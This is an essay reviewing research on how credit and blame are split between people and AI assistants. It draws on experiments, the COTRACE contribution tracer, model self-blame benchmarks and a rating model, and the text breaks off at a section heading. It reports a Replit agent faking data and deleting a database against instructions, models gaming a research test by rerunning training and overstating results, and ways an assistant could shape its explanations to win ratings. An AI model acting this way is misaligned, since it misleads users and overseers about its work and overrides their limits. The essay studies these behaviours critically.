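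In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared the perspectives of someone involved and an onlooker in a single experiment. In their story, a bank employee processes loan applications with a partner, and the team turns out to have discriminated against some applicants. The story doesn't show which of them caused this. The 601 readers either imagined being the employee or judged someone else in that position, and rated the employee's responsibility from 0 to 100.

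| Who the reader was judging | Employee with a human partner | Employee with an AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves, in the employee's place | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| Another person | 55.1 | 64.1 |

Readers who imagined being the employee accepted about 10 points more responsibility when their partner was an AI. Three other experiments, with 1,200 people in all, found differences of 7 to 14 points in the same direction. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to readers seeing the AI as less free to act on its own judgment, which left more of the responsibility with the human.

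Readers were also easier on themselves than on another person, by about 10 points with a human partner and 8 with an AI. An AI partner raised the share of blame they accepted but hardly reduced this leniency. This is some evidence against the idea that people have less pride at stake with a machine. But the bank story was hypothetical, whereas the quiz produced a score that people cared about. Neither experiment combined a real task with a working AI, so the idea remains a plausible guess. Every bank story was about a failure, so the stories can't show how people would share credit.

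A developer who pays people to read and score finished conversations collects onlookers' judgments. If the bank and car stories are a guide, these raters will hold the bookkeeper more responsible for a failed job search than the bookkeeper would, and they may credit the assistant generously for a successful one. They might therefore score an account highly when the user would not.

### Who made the choice

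The AI's freedom to choose also affects how much blame it gets. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to read stories about hacking bank accounts and rate how much they blamed the person and the AI, on separate scales from 0 to 100. The stories varied in who set the goal, who chose the means and who did the hacking.

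| What happens in the story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person tells the AI to make money by hacking; AI hacks | 87 | 47 |
| Person tells the AI to make money; AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells the person to make money by hacking; person hacks | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells the person to make money; person chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

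When the AI rather than the person chose to hack, the person's blame fell by 37 points and the AI's rose by 26. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no further difference, and readers still gave the person a blame rating of 49. Readers also blamed a person who decided to hack more than an AI that did so, with ratings of 94 and 74. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, readers blamed the person more in either role.

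Most users who ask an assistant to "find me a job" let it decide how. If it chooses forty unsuitable firms, these results suggest that it will get more of the blame than if the user had named the firms. An assistant could avoid some of that blame by asking the user to approve the list first, even if the user knows too little about the firms to improve it. Similarly, customers who chose to take part in a service seemed to accept more of the blame when they were disappointed with it.

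Adding another party to the story also changed the blame. When Carro and Lagnado introduced a developer who had skipped safety tests, readers saw the developer as a major cause. They rated the user as less of a cause than before, but the AI about the same. In another version, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user's actions were the same.

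Each version had separately recruited readers, so some of that drop may reflect differences between the readers rather than the stories. If the effect is real, an assistant could make a user feel less at fault just by describing itself in more detail. For example, an assistant that says "My language model chose the firms and my search tool collected the adverts" instead of "I chose the firms" gives the user two things to blame rather than one.

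People's expectations of technology also affect whom they blame. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, had 48 people judge workplace stories about a human analyst and an AI system. The more strongly people held what the researchers call perfect automation beliefs, the more they blamed the AI and the less they blamed the analyst. People who considered themselves AI experts also blamed the AI more after an error. An assistant that makes itself sound infallible at the start may therefore get worse ratings after a failure.

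### When the result comes late

Readers of the hacking stories knew exactly what each party had done, but a bookkeeper looking back on two months of decisions has to work that out. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied a smaller version of this problem in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. Their 26 players each commanded five aircraft in six naval battles, with separate AI advisers for attack and defence. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, each adviser recommended how many aircraft to use in its area, and the player made the decision. Players saw the final score after the battle.

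The defence adviser gave the more damaging advice. Players scored best when they sent out defenders late and a few at a time, but this adviser favoured sending them immediately and together. The timing of attacks mattered less. Yet after a bad battle, players often left their defence as it was and, against the attack adviser's advice, delayed their attacks. After a good battle, they mostly kept attacking at the same time as before.

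Parakh and Feigh conclude that players often blamed the wrong adviser. They inferred this from the players' moves, but a player who holds back attackers after a defeat may simply want a reserve. They asked players after each battle whether either adviser had given a completely wrong suggestion, but did not analyse the answers. They also identified the best defence by seeing which one scored highest in these battles, so they can't be sure it was the best possible.

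Even so, a bookkeeper with no job offers might make this mistake by asking for better letters when the real problem was the choice of firms. If the developer asks for only one rating of the assistant, the rating won't reveal the mistake. The assistant could also encourage the mistake by writing "I'll make the letters stronger next time", which sounds like a frank admission.

Parakh and Feigh also describe a 2025 study by Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso on everyday AI systems. People tended to share responsibility for good outcomes but to blame bad ones on a single party, sometimes the person and sometimes the AI. An average would hide this pattern, because if half of all users blame only themselves and half blame only the assistant, the average responsibility share is 0.5, the same as if everyone had split the blame evenly. Users who want to blame a single party might also be easier to influence,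 because the assistant would only need to affect which one they choose.

### Showing people who contributed what

A record of who did what could help users who can't reconstruct it themselves. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a program called COTRACE that produces one from a conversation. It treats a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of requirements, which are the smallest conditions that someone can check separately. For a job search, the outcome might be a list of suitable vacancies, and the requirements might look like this:

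| Requirement | Who stated it | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Within an hour of home | User | The user's own idea |
| Part-time work is acceptable | User | The assistant asked about hours |
| Firms with fewer than 50 staff | Assistant | The assistant's own idea |
| At least one other bookkeeper on the staff | Assistant | The assistant's own idea |

COTRACE uses language models to do this in four stages:

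1. It finds the desired outcomes and breaks each message into small actions, such as asking a question or proposing an idea. It labels an action as shaping the goal, carrying out the work or neither.
2. It extracts the requirements and records who created, changed or deleted each one.
3. It judges whether earlier actions led to each requirement directly, indirectly or not at all. In the example, the assistant's question about hours indirectly led to the requirement about part-time work.
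4. It gives each link an influence score and adds up the scores for each speaker, keeping goal-shaping separate from carrying out the work.

COTRACE includes indirect links because people often overlook them. For example, a user who writes "part-time is fine" will probably remember the idea as their own and forget the question that prompted it. The researchers checked samples by hand and found COTRACE's output over 90% accurate.

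They then applied COTRACE to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Models made 11–26% of the contributions that shaped the goal, depending on the task, but 96–99% of the contributions to carrying out the work. The models rarely set the overall aim but had more influence on the details, and in data analysis they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. A user who remembers being in charge may therefore be right about having set the aim but wrong about having made many of the choices that determined the result.

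To see whether this information changes people's minds, the researchers had ten frequent AI users plan a trip with a language model. The participants rated their own and the model's contributions from 1 to 5, looked through COTRACE's analysis of their conversation, and then rated the contributions again. The last column shows the size of the rating changes, regardless of direction.

| What participants rated | Average change | Average size of change |
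|---|---|---|
| Own part in carrying out the work | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| AI's part in carrying out the work | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Own part in shaping the goals | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| AI's part in shaping the goals | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Satisfaction with the AI | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The largest change was a drop of nearly two points, on a five-point scale, in how much of the work participants thought they had done themselves. The two numbers in that row match in size, so nobody can have raised this rating. Opinions about the AI's part in shaping the goals also moved a lot, but in both directions, so the average barely changed. Nine of the ten participants said the analysis had shown them something they hadn't noticed. One said they agreed with the final plan but "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

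Satisfaction moved much less. The reverse happened with Sam, the animated game partner, whose accounts affected its ratings more than they affected players' views of who was responsible. But the participants had only planned a trip, so there was no success or failure to take credit or blame for. A bookkeeper who has gone two months without a job offer might react more strongly to learning that the assistant chose the firms.

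### If the display is wrong, or the agent writes it

Everyone in the experiment saw an analysis that was meant to be accurate, so the results don't show whether people were responding to the evidence or just to the scores. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have anchored on the scores, moving their own ratings towards whatever figures they saw, but think participants also used the explanations and requirements listed beside them. A researcher could test this by giving some users scores from a different conversation. If their ratings moved just as far, inaccurate scores would be about as persuasive as accurate ones.

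People might be less likely to resist errors that flatter them. People who learned a movement from a robot tended to accept its praise and dismiss its criticism, although both were random. By the same logic, a display that exaggerates the user's part in a success should meet little resistance. However, participants in the COTRACE experiment readily gave up credit for carrying out the work, perhaps because few people take much pride in typing up an itinerary.

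A display can also mislead when all its entries are true. In the job-search example, the user and the assistant each stated two requirements. If the assistant's question about hours isn't counted, the assistant's share is 2 out of 4, or 50%. If the question counts as much as stating a requirement, the share is 3 out of 5, or 60%. An assistant that wrote its own display could use the higher figure after an offer and the lower one after a failure. It could also list only the requirements that suited it.

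Even if a separate program writes the display, the assistant can still affect the contributions that program counts. In simulations where language models played both user and assistant, Kim and colleagues compared assistants that had to send a message before using a tool with assistants that could act without one. Those that had to write first contributed directly to 42.9% of the requirements, compared with 24.5% for the others. When the simulated users gave vaguer instructions, the assistant's share rose from 31% to 70%. But the number of requirements had almost no correlation with the quality of the finished work (−0.002). An assistant might therefore raise its share by announcing more plans without improving them.

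The shares also don't show which requirement decided the result. Suppose small firms stopped hiring while large ones kept hiring. The assistant's limit of 50 staff may have caused the search to fail, even though it is only one of four requirements. To judge the assistant's responsibility, the user needs to know what would have happened without that limit, which COTRACE doesn't estimate.

### Contribution and accountability

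Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that contribution traces, including COTRACE, can't settle who should answer for a result, even if they show exactly who contributed what. In peer review, for example, two reviewers might each submit a criticism that a language model wrote. One has checked it against the paper and can defend it, while the other can't. A trace would show the same origin for both criticisms, but only the first reviewer has taken responsibility for the judgment. Ye therefore treats a trace as evidence for deciding who is accountable, and proposes that institutions specify which judgments a person must be able to explain and defend.

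Ye's paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but a small test of COTRACE illustrates the point. Two graduate students acting as teaching assistants reviewed how students had used a language model on an assignment and found broadly similar patterns of use. But for one student's work, one reviewer gave a mark of 0 and the other kept the original mark of 100. They disagreed about what the student had been allowed to delegate, or how much it should matter, and no record of the conversation could resolve that.

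A user who rates an assistant faces the same difficulty. If the bookkeeper approved the list of forty firms, a trace might record the choice as partly theirs. But someone who glanced at the unfamiliar names and clicked "approve" had little real control over the choice. Ye cites research on "moral crumple zones", where people hold the nearest human responsible even though that person could have done little. An approval button could put the bookkeeper in that position, and the trace would correctly show that they approved the list.

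A trace can also miss what the assistant was supposed to do without being told. The bookkeeper may never have written "apply before the closing date" because it seemed too obvious. COTRACE works from explicit goals, so it might have no such requirement to trace and would count the twelve late letters only as work the assistant did.

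## What language models say about who caused a failure

A user who has no record of who did what can still ask the assistant. Researchers scripted what the machines said in the experiments with Pepper, Sam and the voice assistants, so the results show how people react to an excuse or a confession, but not how often a machine would offer one. A language model generates its own explanation. If the bookkeeper asks why two months of applications failed, the model could name the hiring freeze, the skipped practice or the twelve late letters, and its training makes some of those answers more likely than others.

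### The same failure from two roles

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested whether models explain a failure differently when they see it as their own. They first had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, write 200 short records of work that went wrong. In half, an AI agent does a job for a person. In the other half, one agent plans the work and another carries it out.

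The fault is always debatable. In one example, an agent receives a request to clean up a file of code with "a lot of dead imports and unused functions". It removes 12 lines that fit this description and reports that it has finished. The requester probably also wanted the program to keep working but didn't say so, and the agent never checked. A reader could blame the request for being vague or the agent for not asking.

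Each model judged every record twice. Once it read that it was the agent in the record, and once that it was a reviewer looking at another agent's work. Both times it had to choose between an internal cause, meaning something the agent did wrong, and an external one, such as unclear instructions. Li and colleagues were looking for the asymmetry that Jones and Nisbett proposed in people, where the agent blames the circumstances and the reviewer blames the agent. These are the results for the 100 records that involve a person:

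| Model | Agent blames outside causes, reviewer blames the agent | Both blame the agent | Both blame outside causes | Agent blames itself, reviewer blames outside causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 51 | 16 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 72 | 5 | 1 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 74 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 79 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 83 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 94 | 0 | 1 |

A model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next, so a few would change even if the role made no difference. These random changes should go about equally in both directions, so the last column is a useful check. GPT-5 switched 22 times in the predicted direction and once in the other, which is far too uneven to be chance. GPT-5.1's split of five to one could easily be chance.

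The asymmetry is therefore real in most of these models, but it is the smaller part of the table. Every model's most common pair of answers was to blame the agent in both roles. Adding up the columns gives the number of cases, out of 100, in which a model blamed itself when it read that it was the agent. The same sum for the other half of the benchmark shows what happened when the other party was a planning agent:

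| Model | Blamed itself when working for a person | Blamed itself when working for another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 43 |
| QwQ-32B | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 95 | 45 |

As reviewers, the six models also faulted the agent more often when it served a person. They faulted it in 80 to 99 of the cases with a person and in 53 to 65 of the cases with a planner. The models were therefore more likely to fault an assistant that was serving a human, whether or not they thought they were that assistant, so the pattern doesn't show that models take the blame to please people. The two halves also contain different stories, and the planners' instructions may have been worse than the people's.

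### Failures with no right answer

Li and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to avoid giving the cases a definite cause, so that any consistent difference between the roles would have to come from the roles themselves. This works for measuring the difference, but it means we can't tell whether GPT-5.1 was honest or over-apologetic when it blamed the agent 94 times out of 100. The blame may well have been sensible. They also told it to include a request that leaves out a constraint which "seems obvious to a human", and an agent that misses something obvious is fairly easy to fault.

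The models also had no way to answer "both", the answer over half the players gave about their shared loss with Sam. A model that splits the blame 55 to 45 has to give the same answer as one that splits it 100 to 0, so small changes of emphasis between the roles can look like complete reversals.

Some of the shift may come from the reviewer being strict, and the agent may not be making excuses at all. In the cases with a person, the second set of instructions cast the model as a quality reviewer, and someone with that job might reasonably look for faults in the product rather than in the customer.

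The models in the test were also in a different position from a bookkeeper's assistant, because they read about a failure they had not produced and no user was waiting to read or rate the answer. All the cases were failures, so the test doesn't show who would claim credit for a job offer. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both date from 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, which may behave differently.

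### Who causes breakdowns in real conversations

To judge whether a model blames itself too much, we need to know how often it is at fault. The largest study to estimate this, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), analysed 249,834 conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's assistant. It looked for "friction", defined as anything that slows the user's progress, from a vague request to a made-up fact. A language model labelled the conversations so that no researcher had to read them.

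Just under half of the conversations (49.7%) contained friction. The last column below works out each source's share of all conversations.

| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 19.4% | 9.6% |
| The model | 38.6% | 19.2% |
| Both | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Users mostly caused friction by leaving out details, and models by reaching the limits of what they could do (28.5% of conversations with friction) or by making things up (8.3%). When both contributed, the user was typically vague and the model then misread the request. The stories in Li and colleagues' benchmark are very similar, which suggests that neither of the two permitted answers was right for many of them.

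If these shares are accurate, a model that always took all the blame would be right about 39% of the time. It would leave out the user's part in another 42% of cases and apologise for something the user did in the remaining 19%. Always blaming the user would be much worse. But an apology that leaves out the user's part also does harm, because a bookkeeper who is never told that "find me something nearby" was too vague will write the same thing next time.

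The labels are less reliable than the size of the sample suggests. Shao and colleagues tuned the instructions for each kind of label on ten conversations, raising agreement with their own judgment from 56% to 100%. They then checked that the labels varied across 10,000 more conversations, which doesn't show that the labels were correct. The labels are also a language model's outside opinions about who caused a problem. Li and colleagues found that models judging from the outside readily blame the assistant, so the model's true share could be lower. The sample also left out Anthropic's agent products, so it contains nothing quite like a two-month job search.

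### Training a model to check the evidence

Li and colleagues also tried to remove the asymmetry by training. They needed failures with a known cause, so they used two-stage tasks. A search step finds evidence, and then a model uses it to answer a question about a company's finances or to write a database query. The cause of a failure is external to the answering model if the search missed something essential, and internal if the evidence was all there but the answer was still wrong.

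They had GPT-5.1 write out examples of how to reason about each case, in three steps:

1. The thesis gives the role's first reaction. An agent complains that the evidence is incomplete, or a reviewer calls the agent incompetent.
2. The antithesis compares that reaction with the evidence.
3. The synthesis names the cause and chooses what to do next: search again, revise the answer or confirm it.

Each case had two examples, one starting from the view of a defensive agent and the other from that of a critical reviewer, and both had to reach the same conclusion. A job-search assistant that reasoned this way might first blame firms for freezing hiring, then check the dates on its letters and name both the freeze and the twelve missed deadlines as causes.

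The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generated eight answers to each question. Each answer's reward was R₁ + 2R₂ + 4R₃, where R₁ rewards following the three-step format, R₂ rewards naming the right cause and R₃ rewards answering the question correctly. They call the result ReTAS. In the table, "asymmetry" is the percentage of cases in which the agent blamed outside causes and the reviewer blamed the agent.

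| Version of Qwen3-4B | Finance: right cause | Finance: asymmetry | Database: right cause | Database: asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, in both roles | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Untrained, told to use the three steps | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

ReTAS also answered more of the questions correctly, perhaps because a model that detects missing evidence can look for it. ReTAS found the right cause more often than several much larger untrained models.

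In this test the researchers explicitly asked for a defensive agent and a critical reviewer, so the untrained model's asymmetry may largely reflect those instructions. A model that gave the same answer every time would also have no asymmetry. Nothing had gone wrong in 672 of the 1,034 database cases used for testing, so if the accuracy figure covers all of them, a model that always answered "no fault" would have scored 65%, slightly better than ReTAS. On the finance questions, always choosing the most common label would have scored only 42%, and ReTAS did learn something useful about causes there.

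Li and colleagues then tested the finance-trained version on their original benchmark. In the cases between two agents, the asymmetry fell from 29% to 11%. In the cases with a person, ReTAS blamed the agent less often than any of the comparison models did. They see this as fairer to the agent, and it may be, but the cases with a person have no right answer, and a developer could describe the same change as an assistant learning to blame its users.

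### Credit and blame between agents

Two later studies weaken the case that models are generally self-serving. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a game that 764 people had already played in pairs. Each player chose one of nine places to look for food. Places further out had more food but a greater risk of a predator attack. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the result. Each player then rated their own share of the credit or blame from 0 to 1.

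People claimed 0.081 more credit for successes than blame for failures. The agents, 800 copies of a Llama model instructed to be cautious, neutral or bold, claimed only 0.031 more. Their difference was smaller partly because they answered "half each" 74% of the time.

On average, both people and agents took more credit than blame, but the gap came mainly from different partners. Among people, it came from the more cautious partner, who took 0.47 of the credit but only 0.30 of the blame. That is partly fair, since the bolder partner had pulled the pair towards the predator. Among agents, it came from the bolder partner, who took 0.66 of the credit and 0.57 of the blame. The gap for bolder partners was about 0.10 among agents, compared with 0.02 among people. Agents were therefore less self-serving than people overall, but more self-serving as the bolder partner, where taking less blame was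 harder to justify.

Okada and colleagues tested only one model, and it always played with a copy of itself. They also warn that what the agents said about responsibility was largely unrelated to how they compromised with their partners, so an agent could accept half the blame and then not change its behavior.

The other study found a pattern that could easily be mistaken for excuse-making. In *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026), six agents handled successive stages of a supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods in a shop. Arslan planted a defect at one stage, and the agents' reports could include a guess about where it had started. When each stage belonged to a different company, agents running on GPT-4.1 mini correctly traced 37.2% of the defects that began at other companies but only 6.1% of those that began at their own. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were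 63.8% and 18.5%.

The agents' positions in the process explain this pattern better than six firms protecting themselves. An agent at the stage where the defect entered sees it arrive with the incoming material, so it looks for the cause at an earlier stage. Arslan checked this with a version in which one company ran every stage and no agent had another firm to blame. One stage after the defect, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending only on where the defect had entered. Company boundaries made little difference at three matched positions, where accuracy was 97.7%, 5.4% and 16.4% with one company, and 97.6%, 1.6% and 17.3% with three.

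When a record was missing, GPT-4.1 mini also blamed the first stage 95% of the time, regardless of where the record had gone missing. In a smaller sample, this bias could be mistaken for strategic behavior, because an agent at any later stage would have seemed to be protecting itself. The same bias would have made an agent at the first stage seem candid.

The suggested causes affected where other models thought a defect had started, even though the suggestions weren't self-serving. Arslan had a separate model read the reports and decide where each defect had started. In the GPT-4.1 mini chains, when none of the agents had named the true origin, this auditor found it only 4.1% of the time. After Arslan deleted only the clause stating the suspected origin, the auditor found it 45.2% of the time. When the agents had been right, the deletion lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.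 More capable auditors were misled too. In the same kind of chain, removing wrong suggestions raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%.

A developer might use a language model to judge why job searches fail because it is cheaper than asking people. These results suggest that the model would often repeat whatever cause the assistant had named.

### Confessions after the fact

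In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building a program with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-English instructions. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and had lied about a code test. The agent then deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing without permission.

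The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote, "This was a catastrophic failure on my part." It admitted running commands without authorisation and ignoring explicit instructions. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying that it also "panicked". It didn't blame Lemkin or the software.

The agent deserved most of the blame it accepted, but its confession was incomplete. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones. A missing safeguard was therefore part of the cause, but the agent blamed only itself. Its claim that it "panicked" is also doubtful. Panic is an explanation people easily understand, but the agent had no evident way of knowing that anything like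 it had caused the deletion.

The agent's most harmful error was telling Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that restoring it was impossible. He tried anyway and restored it. The technology site The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The error made the agent look worse, so it's hard to call it an excuse. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's statement. A user who believed the whole confession might have given up on recoverable data.

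A smaller incident shows an account changing from one message to the next. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes how an investor called Matt Smith received 72 eggs after an AI agent filled his online shopping cart. The agent's explanations came in this order:

| What the agent wrote | What supported it |
|---|---|
| It had no good answer and could find no note explaining the number | The absence of a note |
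| It had misread the line for eggs in a photo of the shopping list | Nothing; Smith replied that the list had no such line |
| It had added the eggs for no reason, "and that's on me" | Smith's correction |

The agent's first answer was the best one. A language model can reread the messages and notes from an earlier task, but if they don't record why it made a choice, it has to guess, much as an onlooker would. When Smith pressed for a reason, the agent gave a plausible one, and when he ruled that out, it accepted the blame. "For no reason" was also a guess. A note written when the agent chose the eggs could have shown why it chose them.

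The agent had also begun by saying that it put the eggs in "the cart you checked out". Smith had approved the order, so he had a chance to catch the mistake. The agent may have been hinting that he shared the blame or only describing what happened, but it had dropped the point by its last message. Both agents' final accounts were simpler than the facts and harder on themselves.

We can't estimate from two incidents how often this happens, especially since people post the strangest conversations. An agent that calmly explained a hiring freeze would not have made the news. Both users also demanded an explanation, and Lemkin invited a confession by asking the agent to rate the severity of its actions out of 100.

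### Success that nobody has checked yet

Agents seem much less modest when they report on their own work before anyone has found fault with it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent method that human researchers had published and that neither model had seen.

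Fable 5's method did not help. Sol's method, which seems to copy earlier work, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after adjusting for slower training. Both models still wrote reports that implied success.

Part of the trick was to repeat nearly identical training runs until one scored well. Suppose a useless method's scores vary randomly around the old method's average, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, a single run will show no gain, but the best of ten will show a gain of about 1.5 points. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model during training). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's report left them out.

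The reports also described the new methods in detail and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the reports "weren't directly untrue". The reports were still self-serving in the strict sense, because their readers would have given the models credit that belonged to chance and to other researchers.

Newer models did something similar. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human method, scored highest by partly rebuilding that method and didn't mention where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score.

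Owen and Bye say the behaviour was likely "reward hacking", which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The notes show that both models recognised the reruns would falsely raise their scores. But Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. They also describe only a few attempts at one very hard task, where an honest report would have had little success to describe.

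The Replit agent also fits this pattern, if Lemkin's account is right, because its fake reports came before the deletion and its confession came after. An agent may overstate its work while the user can't see the problem, then blame itself once the user can. For the bookkeeper, that would mean two months of cheerful messages about forty well-targeted applications, then a full apology when no offer came. Neither the messages nor the apology would do much to help the bookkeeper find out that the letters had gone out late.

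I think this describes recent models better than a general tendency to make excuses does. Models did make excuses in Li and colleagues' benchmark, but excuses were already rare in GPT-5.1 when the other party was a person. The evidence for self-blame is suggestive, since it comes from stories with no right answer and two conversations that users chose to publish. The evidence for overstated success involves the newest models and the most careful checking, but all of it comes from research tasks.

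### Whether ratings taught them this

Training on ratings could reward an assistant for pleasing people, which might explain why it would apologise to an annoyed user and report good news to a hopeful one. But none of these studies compared a model before and after such training, and a model could have learned both habits in other ways.

Language models may pick up this habit from ordinary text. They first learn by predicting what people have written, which includes many apologies, excuses and optimistic progress reports. Li and colleagues think models inherit the actor-observer asymmetry this way. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when models explained the successes and failures of made-up people. The models tended to credit success to effort or ability and attribute failure to bad luck or a difficult task, although the smallest of the three favoured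 luck and difficulty for both. Flattering a fictional student serves no purpose, so the models may simply be repeating a polite way of talking about results. But developers usually also train such models on people's preferences, so the finding doesn't rule out those ratings as a source.

Rewards that don't come from human ratings can also change how a model assigns blame. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, a version of Qwen3-4B trained only to imitate the written examples showed an asymmetry of 10.6% on the database questions. The asymmetry rose to 27.2% when they added reinforcement learning that rewarded the format and correct answers but not naming the correct cause. Leaving out the reward for the correct cause doesn't fully explain the rise, because the asymmetry also rose, to 22.8%, when they kept that reward and dropped the one for correct answers. The safest conclusion is that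 a model's explanations can shift while a developer is training it for something else.

Epoch AI's result may have a similar origin. Developers train models on many tasks that a computer can score, such as passing a program's tests. A model that learns to raise these scores by any available means might keep that habit when it writes a research report. Training on users' approval could produce the same report, so readers can't tell from the text which kind of training caused it.

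OpenAI made both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 blamed itself in 95 of the cases with a person, while GPT-5 did so in 73. Something in OpenAI's training probably caused the difference, but the benchmark results don't show what it was. GPT-5.1 also wrote the cases, which may have made its answers more consistent.

A developer could test whether training on ratings changes how a model assigns credit and blame by comparing copies saved before and after that training. Each copy would explain the same successes and failures, whose causes the developer already knows, to a user who is either pleased or upset. If the later copy blamed itself more often even when the user was at fault, or reported more successes when the real number hadn't increased, the ratings would be the most likely cause.

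## Training an agent on ratings given after the outcome

How far such training could shift a model's accounts depends on how much an account can add to a rating. A simple illustrative model, with invented numbers, helps to work this out:

rating = b + w·v + m

Here b is the neutral rating, which the user would give if there were no result to judge, and w is the responsibility share. The value of the outcome, v, is +1 for a job offer and −1 for no offer. The last term, m, measures how pleasant the account is to hear and is negative for an unpleasant one. If b is 3 and each unit is worth two stars, this is the same invented scale as before, with m added.

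The true cause of the result isn't in the formula, so it affects the rating only if it changes w or m. For example, the user might check the dates on the letters and stop believing the assistant.

### What an account is worth

Suppose 60% of job searches end in an offer, users give the assistant half the responsibility whatever happens, and m is zero. The result then adds an average of 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the neutral rating. The table compares this with two ways of raising it.

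| | Success rate | w after success | w after failure | Average gain over b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed accounts | 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Self-serving accounts | 60% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Better work, even-handed accounts | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

Self-serving accounts raise an assistant's ratings as much as finding jobs for another 30 in every 100 users would. Assistants may be unable to find those extra jobs during a hiring freeze, but they can still change how their last message explains the outcome.

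The effect of the self-serving accounts would also be detectable sooner. Suppose a better way of writing letters raises the success rate from 60% to 65%. That adds 0.05 to the average rating, a sixth of what the self-serving accounts add. The number of ratings needed to tell a difference from chance is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so detecting the effect of the better letters as reliably would take about 36 times as many job searches.

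After a failure, the assistant can choose between several accounts:

| Account of the failure | w | m | Change from b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was my fault" | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| "It was your fault" | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| "It was bad luck" | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

Blaming bad luck gets the best rating here. Blaming the user takes the most responsibility off the assistant, but the lost goodwill lowers the rating by more than the reduced responsibility raises it. Self-blame adds 0.4 to the assistant's share of responsibility compared with blaming bad luck, so it gets the best rating once its m exceeds 0.4.

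Self-blame may do better than the table suggests. People tend to like machines that take the blame, and Sam's confession hardly changed whom players held responsible. If w stays at 0.5 whatever account the assistant gives, the three changes become −0.2, −0.9 and −0.5, and self-blame does best as long as users find it at all pleasant to hear.

After a success, the assistant's rating rises with the share of credit the user gives it (w), but it also depends on how the user reacts to the remark itself (m), and claiming credit may annoy them. If "my letters won this" gives a w of 0.8 and an m of −0.2, it adds 0.6 to the rating, which is less than the 0.7 added by "you interviewed brilliantly" if that gives a w of 0.4 and an m of 0.3. Training on these numbers would produce an assistant that is modest after successes, even when its letters did win the offer.

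A good excuse for failure also reduces how much real success improves the assistant's ratings. With even-handed accounts, a job offer earns a rating of 0.5 and a failure earns −0.5, a gap of 1.0. Blaming bad luck narrows the gap to 0.8, so each extra job offer raises the average rating by a fifth less.

### How training finds the best account

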